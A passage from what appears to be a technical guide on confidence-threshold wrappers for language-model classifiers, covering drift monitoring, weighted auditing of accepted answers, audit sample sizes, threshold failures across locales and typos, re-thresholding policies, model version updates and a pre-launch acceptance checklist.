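A monitor can also track how often the model chooses each action. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed how often each label was the right answer in streams of news articles. Monitors based on confidence detected the change in at most 1% of streams. A test that compared label frequencies in the latest 50 predictions with the usual frequencies detected it in 95% to 99%. Accuracy had not fallen in these streams, so such an alarm is a reason to check some answers but doesn't show that the wrapper is failing.

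### Why reviewed cases give the wrong picture

Employees review and label only the cases the wrapper declined. In the original example, with a threshold of 0.85, they review 300 requests and find that the assistant was right on 180, or 60%. They never see the 80 errors among the 700 accepted answers, so accuracy on the reviewed cases could stay at 60% however much the accepted answers got worse.

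The shop therefore needs to audit a random share of the accepted answers. Similarly, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people who review only the cases where a person and an automated grader disagree are measuring problems the system has already detected. It also recommends storing the threshold and model version with each audited case, so that the team can trace a change in the error rate to its cause.

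Audit labels and review labels can't simply be pooled. If the shop audits 5% of the 700 accepted answers, it gets 35 labels, of which about 31 should be right. Adding the 300 reviewed cases gives 211 right out of 335, or 63%, although the assistant's real accuracy is 80%. Each audited answer stands for 20 accepted ones, so it should count 20 times:

(31 × 20 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.80

### How many cases to audit

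With n audited cases and a true accuracy of θ, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). For 100 cases at 95% accuracy, that is 2.2 percentage points, so a fall to 90% is hard to distinguish from chance. The table gives an alarm rule for several sample sizes. If accuracy is still 95%, each rule raises a false alarm in fewer than 5% of samples.

| Accepted cases audited | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of noticing a fall to 90% |
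|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more | 38% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 55% |
| 200 | 16 or more | 86% |
| 300 | 22 or more | 95% |

About 200 cases is a reasonable minimum. A shop that audits 5% of its accepted answers collects 35 labels per 1,000 requests, so it needs about 5,700 requests to reach 200. Over that time, the fall in accuracy would cause 200 extra errors, costing $1,200. Auditing 20% would cut the wait to about 1,400 requests and the extra errors to 50, but the audits would cost $140 per 1,000 requests instead of $35. As a compromise, the shop could audit lightly in normal times and heavily after a known change.

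The alarm rules assume that the shop counts errors once per batch. Checking after every case would raise more false alarms. A total of 200 cases also gives little evidence about a language that supplied only ten of them.

### Thresholds in other languages

Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on 1,000 English commands, with a guarantee that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right. They then applied it to translations of such commands in 51 other locales, which are combinations of language and region. The guarantee held in 8 locales. In each of the other 43, between 31% and 100% of their calibration samples produced a threshold at which fewer than 95% of accepted answers were right.

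Jev's probabilities stayed well calibrated in every locale, with an ECE between 0.009 and 0.030. The promise failed because it left almost no room for accuracy to fall. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, only 1.2 points above the target. Brom and Weigang call this difference the slack. The promise held in every locale that lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy and failed in every locale that lost 1.2 points or more. A developer can calculate the slack before launch to see how far accuracy can fall before the promise fails.

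Correcting the probabilities separately for each language doesn't solve this. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), Platt scaling lowered ECE in African languages but didn't change the share of questions a model could answer at its English error rate, because the scaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

Choosing a new threshold for each language works better, though a weak model may then accept very few commands. With a threshold set in English, the released multilingual version of Laya met the 95% guarantee only in Japanese. With Learn then Test applied in each locale, it met the guarantee in 35 of 51 locales, but accepted a median of only 45 commands per 1,000.

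A new language also needs its own labels. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that 25 examples were too few to certify 90% accuracy, even if the model got all of them right. Until the shop has enough labels, it should send requests in that language to employees. The code that Khan and Misri published for Laya already works this way, declining any type of question that has no threshold of its own.

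### Typing errors and other small changes

Brom and Weigang also tested thresholds set on clean text on messier versions of the commands. They swapped neighbouring words, removed punctuation and accents, and put typing errors in 10% of the words. Jev's accuracy in English fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but 75% of its thresholds failed to meet the 95% guarantee, which all of them had met on clean text. The accuracy of a version of Laya fine-tuned on clean commands fell from 97.3% to 93.9%, and 97% of its thresholds failed to meet the guarantee.

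High confidence did not protect the model's decisions from typing errors. The researchers searched for the most damaging single typing error in each of 200 Portuguese commands, and these errors changed the fine-tuned model's decision on 27.5% of the commands. In English, when "open temperature" was misspelled as "open temprature", the model classified a weather query as a request to play music, although it had given its original decision a probability of 0.9993.

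Adding such errors to half of the training examples raised accuracy on messy Portuguese text from 93.0% to 94.6%, with no detectable loss on clean text. The calibration set should likewise contain messages as customers type them.

A change too small to notice can still matter. When Brom and Weigang tested the fine-tuned model on new Portuguese commands from the same collection, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%. That one-point drop was enough to make thresholds chosen by Learn then Test violate a 99% guarantee 30% of the time. Near-duplicates between the training and test commands may have inflated the earlier figure.

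### Choosing the threshold again

Once an audit shows that accuracy has fallen, the developer can retrain the model, raise the threshold or do both. Brom and Weigang compared these responses on simulated streams of 9,000 commands, each with a change partway through. In one kind of stream, customers began asking about topics missing from the training data, which lowered the original model's accuracy among accepted answers by 6.0 points. In another, two pairs of labels swapped meanings, which lowered that accuracy by 9.5 points.

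The policies received labels for every escalated command and for a random 5% of the accepted ones. The table shows how often accuracy among the accepted answers was below 95% in windows of 500 commands after the change. Loss is measured in reviews per command, counting a wrong action as ten reviews and retraining as zero.

| Policy | Windows below 95%, new topics | Cost, new topics | Windows below 95%, swapped labels | Cost, swapped labels |
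|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 94% | 0.920 | 96% | 0.883 |
| Retrain every 3,000 commands | 83% | 0.720 | 62% | 0.806 |
| Retrain when the audit shows a problem | 86% | 0.764 | 93% | 0.825 |
| Choose the threshold again in every window | 37% | 0.668 | 21% | 0.773 |
| Re-estimate accuracy at each confidence level, forgetting old labels quickly | 26% | 0.728 | 22% | 0.762 |

The audit-based retraining loop reacted too late. It had only about 25 audited answers per window and required 99% confidence that the promise was broken before retraining. In the median stream, it first retrained 1,924 commands after the new topics appeared and 2,792 after the labels changed. The results didn't support the experiment's preregistered claim that this loop would beat the best alternative. The loop did better when a change was harmless. When the stream switched from Portuguese to English, which hardly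 affected accuracy, the loop kept the promise in every window and had the lowest cost of the nine policies in the main experiment.

The two policies in the last rows never retrain, and they keep the promise more often by sending more cases to people. Choosing the threshold again took 302 reviews per 1,000 commands with the new topics and 572 with the swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for the loop. Based on the published costs, the extra reviews save money only if a wrong action costs more than about seven reviews with the new topics and about nine with the swapped labels. In the shop, a wrong action costs as much as six reviews, so keeping a 95% promise through changes like these would lose money.

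The comparison between renewed thresholds and the loop was exploratory, and even the best policy missed the target in more than a fifth of the windows. After a change this large, someone has to decide whether the model should keep handling these requests.

Raising the threshold after an alarm also fails when the model is confident in its new errors. Saeed and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B for at most 10% errors, then gave it exam questions unlike the calibration data. It answered about two thirds of them, with an error rate of 16.0%. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm lowered the error rate only to 12.5%.

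### When the model changes

A model update can leave average accuracy the same or better and still break the wrapper. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found that some answers that were right under the old version were wrong under the new one, even when the new version was better overall. No single signal, including confidence, was best at predicting these errors across tasks and updates. The shop should therefore run both versions on the same labelled requests and look at the individual answers that got worse.

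Thresholds rarely carry over from one model to another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold across them.

Changing the settings used to run a model can also make its calibration unreliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested a method that returns a set of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated it under various settings for temperature and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory), then ran eight small models under one fixed setting. On a set of exam questions, the answer sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the two settings matched, and 63.9% on average when they didn't. The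 effect varied between models and tasks, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary. A provider can change settings like these without changing the model's name.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined models that grade research proposals. After an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a person reading its comments might not have noticed the change. The study looked at quality grades, but an update can also make a model's confidence scores nearly identical.

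They recommend about 200 test calls before switching versions. If most scores share one value, the developer should not use the new version. If the ranking of the cases has changed more than it does between two runs of the old version, the developer has to score the cases again. If all the scores have moved up or down together, recalibrating is enough. For a wrapper, the test calls should use labelled cases, so that they also show whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

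To make that comparison, the developer needs access to both versions for a while. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions to ask a provider, including how much notice it gives before retiring a version and whether the old and new versions are available at the same time.

### An acceptance test

Someone judging a wrapper should compare it with a simpler system. According to Tang and Zheng, the right comparison depends on where the wrapper sends uncertain cases. If it doesn't send them anywhere, the comparison should be with an ordinary classifier. If it sends them to a stronger model, the comparison should be with a cascade that starts with a cheap language model. If it sends them to people, the evaluation should state how many reviews it allows for. Simple baselines can easily do better than the system being tested. When Brom and Weigang asked Jev whether the next value in a monthly series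 would rise, it was right 54.0% of the time. Always answering "rise" scored 52.2%, and a standard statistical forecast scored 67.3%.

Coverage needs a separate check, because a wrapper can meet any error limit by accepting no cases. Saeed and colleagues' full system never exceeded a 5% error limit on the changed data, but it accepted none of the cases with one model and 1.4% with the other.

The developer should run the whole test before launch and repeat it after any change to the model, prompt, languages or source of requests.

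| Check | What to ask for | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data separation | Different cases for correcting confidence, choosing the threshold and measuring errors, with the last set from a later month | The error rate jumps on the first new cases |
| Calibration by group | Confidence compared with accuracy for each important language and type of request | Overall ECE is low, but one group is wrong far more often than its confidence implies |
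| Selective risk | A lower bound on accuracy among accepted cases that meets the promise | Measured accuracy barely meets the target, and the next sample misses it |
| Coverage | The share of cases accepted, reported beside the error rate | The wrapper keeps its promise but escalates nearly everything |
| Total cost | Errors, reviews and every model call, compared with accepting everything, reviewing everything and always using the stronger model | One of these simple policies costs less |
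| Fallback success | Accuracy of the fallback on the cases it actually receives, with failed calls counted separately | Escalated cases end up no more accurate than the answers they replaced, or timeouts turn into approvals |
| Audit plan | A random sample of accepted cases, an error count that triggers action and a named person to act | All labels come from reviewed cases, and nobody knows last month's error rate among accepted ones |
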